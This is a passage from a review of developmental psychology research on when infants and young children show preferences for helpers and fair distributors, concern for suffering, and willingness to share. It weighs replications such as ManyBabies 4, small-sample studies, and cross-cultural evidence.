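Woo and Hamlin had used the same animations in their own laboratory, and 23 of their 32 infants chose the helper. With samples this small, the two results could differ this much by chance. Margoni and Surian (2018) combined the published and unpublished studies then available and estimated that about two infants in three choose the better-behaved character. If that is the true rate, a rough calculation suggests that a study of 32 infants will find a statistically significant preference only about half the time.

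Schlingloff and colleagues calculated that their data favoured no preference over some preference by 4.6 to 1, which they call moderate support. Their calculation gave equal weight to every possible rate of choosing the helper, including rates nobody expected, so the support for no preference looks somewhat stronger than it would against a more realistic alternative.

The average of two in three may be too high. Margoni and Surian found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. They also found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in those by independent laboratories. Hamlin's group may run the procedure better, or something about its methods may inflate the result. Only a much larger study by many teams could help determine which explanation is right.

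### Thirty-seven laboratories

ManyBabies is a network of infant researchers who run the same experiment in many laboratories. Its fourth project, ManyBabies 4, tested 1,018 infants with the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, registered their plan in advance and published the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They kept 567 infants in the analysis, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, a range that covers both ages in the 2007 study.

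Some infants saw the usual scenes with a climber, while others saw a non-social control in which the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill. If babies simply prefer things that go up, they should favour the character that pushes upwards in both conditions, but if they care about helping, they should favour it only when there is someone to help.

When the characters acted on a climber, 49.34% of infants chose the helper, which pushed the climber up. When they acted on a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. Infants chose the upward pusher slightly more often when it wasn't helping anyone, but this difference was not significant either.

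With 567 infants divided between the two conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from roughly 44% to 55%. Two in three is well outside that range, and the 2007 result of 26 infants out of 28 (93%) is even further outside it.

The study excluded 451 infants, or 44% of those tested. Losses like this are common in infant research. Schlingloff and colleagues excluded 19 of 51, mostly because the infants chose neither character, did not pay attention or became fussy. Exclusions would hide a real preference only if the excluded infants were far more likely to prefer the helper than the other infants were. For the overall rate to reach two in three, almost nine in ten of the excluded infants would have had to prefer the helper, assuming that both conditions lost the same proportion. That is hard to believe, because many of them were probably not following the show.

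Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. A small preference of, say, 53% would still fit their data. But we could infer little about any particular baby from a preference that small, and it would be a poor basis for a claim about when children start to care.

### Did the screen spoil it?

The infants in ManyBabies 4 watched the hill on a screen, while those in the 2007 study saw real puppets. This difference could matter because a baby who has just watched a cartoon square push a cartoon circle may not realise that the cardboard square in front of her is the same character. An earlier analysis by Margoni and Surian found no difference between live shows and films, but *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (Margoni and Tan, 2026), which combined 181 results from 4,036 infants, found that the size of the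 preference varied with whether the show was live or filmed.

The screen cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Salvadori and colleagues found no preference for the helper with live puppets, while Woo and Hamlin found that 23 of 32 infants preferred the helper in animations. In a better, more recent test, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*) showed filmed puppets to 24 infants at home over a video call. A toy bear played with a ball and dropped it. One rabbit always rolled the ball back, and another always ran off with it. Then both rabbits appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?"

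Of the 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. On average, they looked at it for 10.1 seconds and at the other rabbit for 6.6. The person running the call did not know which rabbit was the helpful one. So infants of this age can follow a helping scene on a screen and tell the characters apart afterwards.

Woo and colleagues give other possible reasons why their study found an effect and ManyBabies 4 did not. The ball scene tends to produce larger effects than the hill. Looking may also be a more sensitive measure than a single reach towards a stranger. Finally, many of the infants in ManyBabies 4 took part soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when they may have been especially wary of strangers.

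The lockdowns cannot explain the earlier failures, because Schlingloff and colleagues finished testing in May 2018. The other two reasons are plausible, but the 2007 study also used the hill and measured reaching. If that combination is so insensitive, it is hard to explain why 26 of 28 infants chose the helper.

Looking times are also hard to interpret. Here researchers treat a longer look as a sign of liking, whereas in violation-of-expectation studies they treat it as a sign of surprise. Both readings may be right for their own studies, but a baby could look longer at the helpful rabbit for some third reason, such as remembering it better. The preference is also fragile. In two further experiments, Woo and colleagues had one rabbit act out of character in one of its five scenes. When the odd scene came last, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and when it came first,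 35 of 69 did. The first experiment gives some support to the view that infants notice who helps, but it needs repeating with more than 24 infants, preferably by people who have not worked with Hamlin.

Margoni and Tan still put the average preference at 64%, with a confidence interval from 61% to 68%. They found no evidence of publication bias this time, but larger studies reported smaller effects, a common warning sign that an average is too high. Another reason not to use such averages to judge when care first appears is that Margoni and Surian counted characters who help, comfort or share fairly all as "prosocial", so their average of two in three partly reflects a preference for fairness. Margoni and Surian also found stronger preferences when the characters gave or took something than when they helped or hindered, and the ball scene, where the preference seems easiest to find, involves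 giving and taking.

### Newborns

*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) tested five-day-old babies in a maternity ward, 18 in each condition. Each baby saw two films side by side, looped for up to a minute, and then saw them again. In one film, a grey ball tried to roll up a slope and fell back, and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom.

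The newborns looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds and at the hindering film for 30.1 seconds. Fourteen of the 18 preferred the helping film. In the control films, the first ball never moved by itself, so the second ball was only pushing an object. The newborns showed no significant preference overall between these films. A preregistered repeat of the helping and hindering films with another 18 newborns gave almost the same result, and 14 of the 18 again preferred helping. The team could not repeat the control because Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

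Five-day-olds can hardly have learned this from watching people help each other, but it is doubtful that they were responding to helping. Another experiment in the same paper involved no helping or hindering. A ball moved towards a second ball in one film and away from it in the other, and newborns looked at the approaching ball for 44.5 seconds and the retreating one for 25.1. A general liking for movement that looks sociable would explain both results. Geraci and colleagues say it remains very much an open question whether infants' earliest responses are truly moral.

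In the first helping experiment, the newborns' preference for the helper was large the first time the films played (27.5 seconds of looking against 12.8) but had disappeared by the second. In the control, newborns at first looked longer at the ball that pushed the object down. With 18 babies per group, these patterns may be due to chance, but so may some of the main result. It would also be strange if most newborns preferred helpers while several hundred babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months had no preference. This may be because the newborns were tested by looking and the older babies by reaching. Giving both tests to the same infants could show whether that explains the difference.

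### Blocked goals and hurt victims

Even if the preference is real, it is unclear what it has to do with suffering. An adult may imagine that the climber who fails to reach the top and the bear who loses a ball are disappointed, but neither shows any pain. A baby could prefer the helper without thinking that the hinderer has made anyone feel bad. For example, babies may like characters whose movements fit in with another character's. They may also take helping as a clue to who is close to whom, as the title of *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggests.

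Studies in which one character attacks another come closer to testing how infants respond to harm. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten-month-olds watched an attack and then preferred the victim to both the aggressor and a neutral object. The infants might have chosen the victim over the aggressor only to avoid someone dangerous. Geraci and colleagues cite evidence that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience may also avoid an aggressor, and few people would call that sympathy. The preference for the victim over the neutral object is stronger evidence of sympathy, because the neutral object was just as safe. Chen and colleagues take this preference as evidence that infants can sympathize with a victim who doesn't look distressed. That is possible, but the infants saw an attack and not necessarily any suffering.

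Other researchers have found that infants prefer a character who protects a victim to a bystander who does nothing. Geraci and colleagues report this preference as early as six months, which would make it the best candidate for an early concern about harm. A baby who favours the protector must at least distinguish between stopping an attack and letting it go on, but she need not feel anything for the victim.

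In the experiment most closely related to suffering (Biro, 2023, cited by Woo and colleagues), 12-month-old infants preferred a character who comforted someone in distress to one who ignored them. The Jerusalem team recorded concern in infants' own faces from three months of age, and the Munich team recorded it shortly after 12 months.

There is some evidence that 18-month-olds react to the wrong itself. For her doctoral thesis, *The Prosocial Roots of Children's Developing Morality* (2020), Anja Kaßecker showed all the infants the same film of a person picking up a tool and destroying a picture, and varied only the soundtrack. In one version, an instructor had told the person to destroy the picture with that tool. In another, the instructor had asked for a different tool, so the person broke a harmless convention. In the third, the instructor had forbidden the person to destroy the picture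 at all.

The infants' pupils widened more at the forbidden destruction of a picture than at the use of the wrong tool. The pictures on the screen were identical, so nothing visual can explain the difference. Kaßecker suggests that empathic concern may help children tell moral violations from conventional ones. But pupils also widen with surprise and mental effort, and destroying the picture was more completely disobedient than using the wrong tool. A fairer test would compare destroying a picture with doing something harmless that was just as flatly forbidden.

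The table sorts the scenes by what happens to the victim.

| What infants watch | What the victim goes through | What researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| One character pushes a climber up a hill, another pushes it down | Fails to reach the top | Reaching for the helper at 6 and 10 months in 2007, but no preference in ManyBabies 4 |
| One puppet helps to open a box, another gets in the way | Fails to get a toy | Reaching for the helper at 9 months, then two failed replications |
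| One puppet returns a ball, another takes it | Loses a ball | Reaching for the helper at 5 months, and looking longer at it at 3 and 11 months |
| One character attacks another | An attack | Preference for a protector from 6 months and for the victim at 10 months |
| One character comforts someone, another ignores them | Distress | Preference for the comforter at 12 months |
| A person destroys a picture despite a ban | Damage to a picture | Wider pupils at 18 months |

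The scenes shown to the youngest infants mostly involve no suffering, so results from the hill or ball scenes do not show that concern for suffering begins at five or six months. The hill effect also could not be found by 37 laboratories. The protector result could support a date of six months for a preference about harm, and the comforting result a date of 12 months for a preference about distress. Neither result has enough support to rely on, since before ManyBabies 4 nobody had tested infants' reaching choices on that scale.

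Staged accidents, in which babies at least see a person in pain, are better evidence of early concern about suffering than the helper studies. The helper studies are better compared with studies of babies' preferences for characters who share fairly. Many of the fair-sharing studies also ask infants to choose between two characters, so doubts about that method apply equally to preferences for helpers and for fair sharers.

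## When do infants first expect goods to be shared equally?

Most studies of fairness in infants measure looking rather than reaching, so the failure of the hill experiment does not count directly against them. Earlier research asked children to divide things themselves and suggested that fairness develops late. In one game, each child received a sweet and chose whether an anonymous partner would get one too. Children kept their own sweet either way, yet those under seven or eight did not reliably choose to give the partner one. In 2011 and 2012, three teams instead showed infants how other people divided things, and all three reported signs of fairness in the second year of life.

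### Crackers and milk

In *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, Schmidt and Sommerville showed 47 infants two short films. In one, a woman sits between two others with a bowl of four crackers. She lifts the bowl and says "Yummy!", and the other two push their plates towards her and ask "Please?" She serves each of them with a single movement, while a black screen hides how much she gives. Then she holds up the empty bowl and says "All gone!" The infant then sees two still pictures, one after the other. One shows two crackers on each plate, and the other shows a plate with three and a plate with one. The second film is the same, but with milk.

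On average, infants looked at the unequal pictures for 10.6 seconds and at the equal ones for 8.1. They then saw the same pictures without the women, and looked at the uneven plates and glasses for 7.1 seconds and at the even ones for 7.4, so the uneven arrangement alone did not make them look longer.

Next, each infant picked one of two toys, a Lego brick or a doctor figure, and a familiar experimenter gave her the other one too. A stranger then asked her for a toy for up to 25 seconds. Of the 38 infants with usable results, 12 gave away the toy they had picked, 14 gave away the other one, and 12 gave nothing. Schmidt and Sommerville called the first group altruistic and the second selfish. Eleven of the 12 altruistic infants had looked longer at the unequal division, while 12 of the 14 selfish infants had looked longer at the equal one.

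Schmidt and Sommerville take this as a sign that infants judge the films morally. If infants only knew that people usually divide things equally, their looking should be unrelated to their own generosity. But only 26 infants shared a toy, and the experimenters inferred each infant's favourite from a single choice. An infant who had just received a second toy may have found it more interesting than the first, so giving up the first may not have been a sacrifice.

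It is also unclear why selfish infants would look longer at an equal division. Schmidt and Sommerville point out that the woman's serving movement lasted 15% longer for the favoured recipient, so infants who attended only to the physical events might have expected unequal amounts. This explanation seems strained, because a 15% longer movement hardly suggests a split of three crackers to one. Only 21 of the 38 infants who took both tests looked longer at the unequal division, so the average difference does not show that most 15-month-olds expect equal shares.

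### All or nothing

Researchers then tested younger infants, with mixed results. Twelve-month-olds looked about equally at 3:1 and 2:2 splits shown one after the other. In 2016, Ziv and Sommerville showed both outcomes side by side, and infants of 12 to 15 months looked longer at the unequal one only if they had an older sibling. Six- and nine-month-olds showed no difference in looking time. Another team, also in 2016, reported that ten-month-olds looked longer at an unequal division.

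One explanation is that infants learn about fairness at around ten months. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suspected instead that the difference came from the scenes the infants were shown. Ziv and Sommerville had used four items split 3:1, while the ten-month-olds had seen two items split 2:0, with one recipient getting everything.

To test this, Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues used live scenes with two penguin puppets. The penguins danced, watched an experimenter bring in a plate of cookies, and cheered "Yay, yay!" when she announced them. Each infant saw only one way of dividing the cookies, and ten infants saw each. The table shows how long the infants looked, on average, after the experimenter left.

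| Age | Scene | Unequal division | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Hands out two cookies to lively puppets | 23.0 s | 14.1 s |
| 9 months | Hands out two cookies to lifeless puppets | 14.3 s | 16.4 s |
| 9 months | Removes empty covers, then hands out two cookies | 22.6 s | 14.6 s |
| 9 months | Removes covers from two cookies already in place | 14.1 s | 16.8 s |
| 9 months | Puts two cookies on mats and slides one mat to each puppet | 22.8 s | 15.4 s |
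| 9 months | Does the same with four cookies, split 3:1 or 2:2 | 17.8 s | 20.6 s |
| 4 months | Hands out two cookies to lively puppets | 25.1 s | 12.0 s |
| 4 months | Hands out two cookies to lifeless puppets | 16.0 s | 15.6 s |

Infants looked longer at the unequal division only when the puppets moved and talked. The cookies lay in exactly the same places when the puppets were lifeless, so those scenes are the best evidence against the explanation that infants simply prefer to look at asymmetrical arrangements. The scenes with covers rule out another explanation, that infants expect similar puppets to own the same number of things. Infants did not look longer when the experimenter merely uncovered two cookies in front of one puppet, only when she had handed them out that way.

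Nine-month-olds noticed a 2:0 split but not a 3:1 split, and Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Four cookies may be too many to keep track of. Infants may register whether each puppet got something, but not how much. Or they may compare the amounts but need a bigger gap than 3:1. A 7:1 split would be a useful test, because infants should notice it only if the third explanation is right.

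If these infants register only whether each puppet got something, they may expect only that nobody goes without, which is weaker than expecting equal shares. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, mention a similar objection, that infants in these studies may be reacting to the social exclusion of one character. The scene with the mats partly answers this, because the experimenter slid a mat to each puppet and so paid them equal attention, but one of the mats was empty. A 3:1 split avoids the problem, and the evidence from 3:1 splits begins with infants aged 12 to 15 months.

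### Who was left out at four months

The result at four months is important because babies that young have had little chance to see people share food. But it comes from only 20 infants who saw lively puppets, and it depends heavily on which infants the researchers excluded.

Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues excluded infants who looked until the 45-second limit. Six four-month-olds did so, all of whom had seen the equal division, four of them with lively puppets. The researchers also excluded two infants with extreme looking times, both of whom had seen lively puppets receive equal shares. Including just the four infants who looked at the lively puppets until the limit, at 45 seconds each, would raise the average looking time for the equal division from 12.0 seconds to about 21.4, compared with 25.1 for the unequal one. By a rough calculation, the difference would no longer be statistically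 significant.

Excluding such infants can be reasonable, because young babies sometimes cannot look away from whatever is in front of them. But if infants find an equal division unsurprising, it is odd that so many of these infants were watching one. The pattern was the same at nine months, when all five infants excluded for extreme looking times had seen an equal division, four of them in scenes where the experimenter handed out two cookies to lively puppets.

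Across the four experiments, the average effect of an unequal division was 1.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 in the 76 looking-time studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled. Effects this large from groups of ten tend to shrink when others repeat the experiment. The nine-month result is better supported than the four-month one, because it appeared in three slightly different experiments and fits the earlier finding at ten months, but it still needs testing in larger groups.

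### Choosing the fair distributor

Infants may expect an equal division without preferring whoever makes it. *The developmental roots of fairness* (Geraci and Surian, 2011) provided the first evidence of such a preference. Infants watched cartoons in which one animal gave a disk to each of two recipients and another animal gave both disks to one recipient. The infants then chose between pictures of the two distributors. Hamlin and Tan (2020), in *The Emergence of Moral Responses and Sensitivity*, report that 16-month-olds reached for the fair distributor and 10-month-olds did not. The older infants showed no such preference when lifeless objects replaced the recipients.

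Later studies found a preference at 13, 15 and 17 months. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* tested the 13- and 17-month-olds with a task that took more effort than reaching. Infants watched films of one woman dividing six crackers 3:3 and another dividing them 5:1. Each woman then appeared to drop a toy from the screen into a real box below, and the infant had to leave her parent's lap and walk or crawl to one of the boxes. Infants in both age groups tended to go to the fair woman's box. But the result came from only 30 infants, after the researchers excluded another 19, including 11 who did not respond.

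On this evidence, infants expected equal shares at ten months but did not prefer fair distributors until 13 months or later. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suspect that the ten-month-olds had merely lost track of the cartoon, which involved five kinds of animal. More recent studies support an earlier date for this preference. *Infants’ intention-based evaluations of distributive actions* (Geraci, 2022) reports that nine-month-olds looked longer at a character that had tried to divide things equally, and they reached for it more often. Both distributors had failed to deliver the goods, so the infants could not have been judging by the outcome.

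*Intention-based evaluations of distributive actions by 4-month-olds* (Geraci and Surian, 2023) reports that even four-month-olds preferred to look at the character that had tried to be fair. But when infants of this age watched the failed attempts themselves, they looked longer at the fair ones. In most of this research, longer looking at a fair division would mean that infants had expected an unfair one. Geraci and Surian conclude only that infants noticed the distributors' intentions. Their result supports that conclusion, but it does not show that four-month-olds expect people to be fair.

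If infants develop a preference for fair distributors, they probably do so between 9 and 16 months of age. The reaching studies are small, like the early studies of helpers, so this estimate could still change a great deal.

### What infants see at home

Infants may expect equal shares because they have often seen people divide things equally. The sibling effect that Ziv and Sommerville found supports this explanation, since a child with an older brother or sister sees more sharing. But Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues found that infants with and without siblings reacted similarly to a 2:0 split at both four and nine months.

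Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025), in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, tested 54 Swedish 18-month-olds with a cartoon in which a mouse delivered four bananas to two monkeys. The toddlers then saw a 3:1 and a 2:2 outcome side by side, and 65% looked longer at the unequal one. This preference did not vary significantly with having siblings or with how often parents talked about thoughts and feelings, but it did vary significantly with preschool attendance. On a scale from -1 (looking only at the equal outcome) to +1 (looking only at the unequal one), toddlers who attended preschool averaged 0.31 and the others 0.08.

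The average for toddlers who stayed at home was not clearly different from zero. This would be surprising if every infant expected equal shares from the first year, although individual looking times vary widely. The result fits the idea that toddlers learn about fairness from snack times and disputes over toys, but only 12 of the toddlers attended preschool, and their families may have differed in other ways from the families of those who stayed at home.

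The most direct test of whether infants learn to expect equal sharing compares infants who grow up with different customs. Meristo and Zeidler (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, showed the same cartoon to 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months in Sweden and in two Kenyan communities. The Samburu are mostly semi-nomadic herders with a strict hierarchy of age and gender. The Kikuyu families came from rural areas where hierarchy is weaker and Western-style schooling has more influence. In the cartoon, a circle with eyes either gave two triangles one strawberry each or gave both strawberries to the same triangle.

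Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal division, Samburu infants looked longer at the equal one, and Kikuyu infants looked at both for about the same time. Meristo and Zeidler had predicted this order. They suggest that among the Samburu, people who share things usually know each other for life, so an uneven division today may balance out over the years. An infant would see the uneven divisions but could not track how they balance out. Older Samburu and Kikuyu children also do not divide things equally among themselves or regard equal division as a general norm.

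These infants saw a 2:0 split, which is supposed to be easy to notice, and they were older than the Illinois infants who noticed it. But only about eight to ten infants in each community saw each division. Also, when a task is hard, infants sometimes look longer at the outcome they expect. If the Samburu infants found the cartoon harder to follow, they may have expected equal shares after all. Meristo and Zeidler think this unlikely because all three groups watched equally attentively, but they call for independent confirmation.

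Even if the Kenyan result holds up, infants might still start out expecting equal shares and lose that expectation when the people around them share unequally. Testing Samburu infants at four months could help show whether they have this expectation early on. Without such a test, we cannot safely conclude that infants everywhere expect equal sharing.

### A core concept of justice

Surian and colleagues think that infants understand more than equality. Many psychologists hold that babies are born with some "core knowledge", such as basic expectations about objects and numbers. Surian and colleagues propose adding a concept of justice. They take its content from a sixth-century Roman law definition of justice as the constant will "to render to each his due", and draw four features from it: impartiality, agency, obligatoriness and conflicting claims.

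Impartiality means applying a rule without arbitrary favour. As evidence that young children expect it, Surian and colleagues cite infants who look longer at unequal divisions and toddlers who also take merit into account. Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) found that 21-month-olds expected an experimenter to reward two people when both had done a chore, but not when one had done all the work while the other played. In another study, two puppets asked for help opening a box. Toddlers looked longer when one puppet got help at once and the other had to ask three or five times than when both waited equally long.

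But infants also seem to expect favouritism. At 17 months, they expect a distributor to favour its own group when there is not enough for everyone, and toddlers look longer when a distributor gives more to a subordinate character than to a dominant one. Surian and colleagues suggest that the toddlers may have been anticipating how the dominant character would react. In other cases, toddlers seem to expect people to follow local custom, whether or not that means sharing equally.

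Agency means that only someone who acts can be just or unjust, and here the evidence is better. Infants do not mind how people divide things among lifeless objects, and they notice what a distributor was trying to do. Some evidence suggests that they also consider what others know. Ten-month-olds looked longer when a bystander rewarded an unfair distributor, but not when a barrier had blocked the bystander's view. However, Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues point out that infants of the same age also looked longer when a newcomer, who could not have known who was fair, rewarded the unfair distributor. Infants also need to understand intentions to make sense of helping, fetching or almost anything else people do, so agency is not specific to justice.

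Claims conflict when people want the same thing and cannot all have it. Infants of 10 to 13 months can recognise a conflict between two characters, but Surian and colleagues know of no evidence that this recognition affects how infants judge the way goods are divided. They suspect that people often think about justice when claims conflict, but that conflict is not a necessary part of the concept.

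### Expecting without "ought"

The remaining feature, obligatoriness, is the idea that people owe each other fair treatment. It matters most for whether infants have a concept of justice. The controls with lifeless puppets do not test for it, because an infant could learn how people usually treat each other without thinking that people are obliged to act that way.

Surian and colleagues look for evidence that infants see fairness as an obligation by studying how they connect it with praise, blame, reward and punishment. Fifteen-month-olds who heard a voice praising someone ("She's a good girl!") looked longer at a photo of an unfair distributor than at one of a fair distributor, as if the praise did not fit. When the voice scolded, they looked at both equally. But 13-month-olds looked longer at the unfair distributor when the voice scolded, as if the scolding did fit. The punishment studies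 are also inconsistent. *Preverbal infants' reactions to third-party punishments and rewards* (Geraci and Surian, 2023) reports that nine-month-olds looked longer when a character hit the fair distributor with a stick. In an earlier study, however, ten-month-olds looked longer when someone punished the unfair distributor. Researchers interpreted both results as showing that infants expect unfairness to be punished.

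Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suggest that infants may simply pay closer attention to characters that behave badly. This would explain why ten-month-olds looked longer whenever a newcomer approached the unfair distributor, whether to reward or to punish it. It cannot explain the result with the stick, but it does mean that many of these looks are weak evidence that infants have ideas about what people deserve.

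Better evidence that infants may see fair sharing as an obligation comes from 17-month-olds who watched a member of a group take more than its share. They expected the group's leader to correct this, but did not expect it of a member who was not the leader. This suggests that infants see the unfair share as something to put right, though they might just know that leaders break up quarrels. Infants' own behaviour only partly fits a sense of obligation. Toddlers will touch a screen to play praise for fair characters, but according to *Infants' Understanding of Distributive Fairness as a Test Case* (2018), infants do not spontaneously punish unfair ones.

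Surian and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments link fairness to obligation "only weakly". They propose recording how infants react when people do things that adults consider a duty and things they consider generous but optional. An infant with a concept of obligation should react differently to the two, whereas one who merely likes kind behaviour might not. These studies support the view that infants expect people to divide things equally, probably by nine or ten months in the Western samples, but leave open whether infants think people are obliged to do so.

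### No large replication yet

No one has run a multi-laboratory test for fairness like the one Lucca and colleagues ran for helpers, and Surian and colleagues were still calling for one in 2025. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues report a combined estimate, but it can't replace such a test because it covers only their own four experiments. They calculate that it would take 50 failed studies to overturn their result, but this figure doesn't account for any bias shared by all four experiments, such as one caused by excluding infants who stare at equal divisions.

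The preregistered study by Zeng and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Thirty-two infants aged 12 to 24 months watched a cartoon character stay out of a fight and then divide four strawberries. They showed no significant expectation that the character would divide the strawberries equally, although other infants did expect this of a character that had protected the victim. Watching the character do nothing may have lowered the infants' opinion of it. But if infants expect equal shares only from characters they think well of, earlier studies may have measured what infants expect of nice people rather than of everyone.

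A large study could use lively and lifeless recipients, 2:0 and 3:1 splits, and exclusion rules set in advance. Including infants from communities like the Samburu would be especially useful.

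## When do children act on concern and fairness, and treat them as obligations?

An infant can expect two puppets to get a cookie each without giving anything up. From their second year, children can walk over to someone, hand things over or pat an arm, so researchers can also test what they do about distress or unequal shares.

### Helping, sharing and comforting

Psychologists long treated all kind acts, which they call prosocial behaviour, as one ability. The psychologist Kristen Dunfield thinks this hid real differences. *A construct divided* (Dunfield, 2014) sorts kind acts by the problem they solve. Helping solves a practical problem, such as reaching a dropped clothes peg. Sharing gives someone a thing they want and lack, and comforting relieves distress. In each case, a child must notice the problem, work out what would solve it and want to solve it. Children come to understand goals,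 desires and emotions at different ages, so Dunfield expects helping, sharing and comforting to appear at different ages too.

Dunfield, Kuhlmeier and colleagues (2011), in *Examining the Diversity of Prosocial Behavior*, gave 18- and 24-month-olds chances to help, share with and comfort an unfamiliar adult. In control trials, the adult behaved similarly but needed nothing. For example, she put a toy on the ground instead of reaching for one that was too far away. Children of both ages helped and shared more when the adult had a need, but they rarely comforted her, whether or not she was upset. Children who helped were no more likely than others to share.

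Dunfield's doctoral thesis, *Redefining Prosocial Behaviour* (2010), found that children still did not respond to emotional needs at 30 months. Another study in the thesis found that comforting increased between the ages of two and three. Dunfield concludes that helping comes first, then sharing, then comforting. If so, children share a cracker with someone who wants one before they comfort someone who is crying, which is the opposite of "suffering first".

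Other researchers date comforting earlier. *Here, there and everywhere* puts its start at around 18 months and describes children as fairly proficient by 30 months, while *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* puts it at two years. In the Jerusalem study, many 18-month-olds already tried to help or comfort someone in pain.

These dates conflict partly because the adults gave different amounts of guidance. The claim about proficiency at 30 months rests on an experiment by Margarita Svetlova and colleagues, in which an adult gave up to eight increasingly specific cues about what was wrong and what would help. The 30-month-olds needed fewer cues than the 18-month-olds, and both groups helped more readily with practical problems than with emotional ones. In Dunfield's tasks, the adult never asked for anything, and a toddler may want to comfort a stranger without knowing how.

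Who is upset also matters. The Jerusalem infants saw both their own mothers and an experimenter in pain. Wynn, Bloom and colleagues (2018) argue in *Not Noble Savages after all* that children under four show little spontaneous kindness to real strangers. They cite an experiment in which children helped an adult about half as often if they had not first played a friendly game with that adult, such as rolling a ball back and forth.

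The fact that children start comforting others late is poor evidence that their concern develops late. Both the Jerusalem and the Munich teams found concern in children's faces by 18 months. In her comforting tasks, Dunfield counted only kind words and gestures such as pats and hugs, not facial expressions, because a worried look could be a sign of the child's own distress. Her results do count against the claim that children relieve suffering before they share.

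But sharing in these tasks is not necessarily fairness. Dunfield describes a study in which a child had food and toys and the adult beside her had none. Children at 18 months often shared only after the adult had explicitly said what she wanted, while those at 24 months shared more generously and often immediately. A child could do this because the adult looks hopeful, without comparing what each of them has. Dunfield, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Motivating Moral Behavior*, add that children do not consistently give something up permanently until close to their third birthday. By that standard, sharing and comforting emerge at about the same time.

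The 2019 study also suggests that some children do not find comforting harder than sharing. It compared 14 autistic children with 14 typically developing children of the same non-verbal mental age. The autistic children helped and shared little, but they comforted about as often as the others did. Dunfield and colleagues suggest this may be because a child can offer a kind word without giving up a toy. With 14 children in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a difference in comforting.

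Outside the laboratory, the three kinds of need often occur together. Beier and Dunfield (2018), in *Response*, concede this to a critic and give the example of someone upset about losing a wallet. A toddler who returns a crying brother's toy helps, shares and comforts at once, so the order in which children pass separate tests may mean little at home.

By the age of two, children's kindness depends on more than whether someone is visibly upset. Vaish and Tomasello, in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, report that children between 18 months and two years showed concern for the victim of a harmful act even when she showed no distress, and were kinder to her afterwards. Slightly older children showed less concern for an adult who cried over something trivial than for one who cried just as hard over something serious. Emotional contagion could not easily explain either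 result.

### Fairness at a price

Economists study fairness with games in which one player decides what both players get. In *Egalitarianism in young children*, Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) had 229 Swiss children aged three to eight play three such games with sweets. The partner was anonymous, so the child could not hope for a favour in return.

In the sharing game, the child chose between one sweet each and two sweets for herself with none for the partner. Two of the 23 three- and four-year-olds chose one each when the partner came from their own playschool, kindergarten or school, as did 22% of five- and six-year-olds and 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds. When the partner came from a different school, 12% of the seven- and eight-year-olds shared.

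In the other two games, the child got one sweet whatever she chose. She could give the partner one or none in the first game, and one or two in the second. A child who wanted the partner to have more would give one sweet in the first game and two in the second. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, 60% chose one sweet each in both games, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. These children preferred equal amounts, even when they could have given the partner more without getting less themselves.

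Blake and Rand (2010) let 288 children aged three to six give stickers to an anonymous child. Many more of the older children gave at least one, but the children who gave any gave a similar proportion at every age, about half when the stickers were their least favourites. Children of all ages gave away fewer of their favourite stickers.

### "I should, but I won't"

Three-year-olds may keep their sweets because they do not know that they should share. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, tested this explanation at a science museum in Boston. Each child received four scented stickers in a favourite colour. Some children could put any number in an envelope for another child, while others said how many they *should* give. In a second study, another group predicted how many they *would* give. The table shows the average number of stickers, where two is an equal split.

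| Age | Should give | Predicted they would give | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 years | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 years | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 years | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

This is the clearest example of the knowledge–behaviour gap. Children of all ages endorsed roughly equal shares, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to giving them. The three columns come from different children, but the gap also appeared within individuals, as 70% of three- and four-year-olds gave less than they said another child should give, compared with 24% of seven- and eight-year-olds. These figures are rough because only 11 of the youngest children had the chance to share.

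Smith and colleagues rule out some simple explanations. The younger children thought the rule applied to them, since they said that they should share equally. They also didn't expect other children to be selfish. The three- and four-year-olds guessed that another child had left them 2.82 stickers out of four on average, though this may have been wishful thinking.

Weak willpower is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Smith and colleagues asked the children who shared to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon, which required them to hold back the obvious answer. Children who did better at this shared more, but only because they were older. The younger children also predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, so they had not planned to be fair and then given in to temptation. However, *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances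 Sharing in Preschoolers* reports in its title that preschoolers share more after a prompt to think about self-control. Self-control could affect how much a child gives on a particular day without explaining why eight-year-olds give more than four-year-olds.

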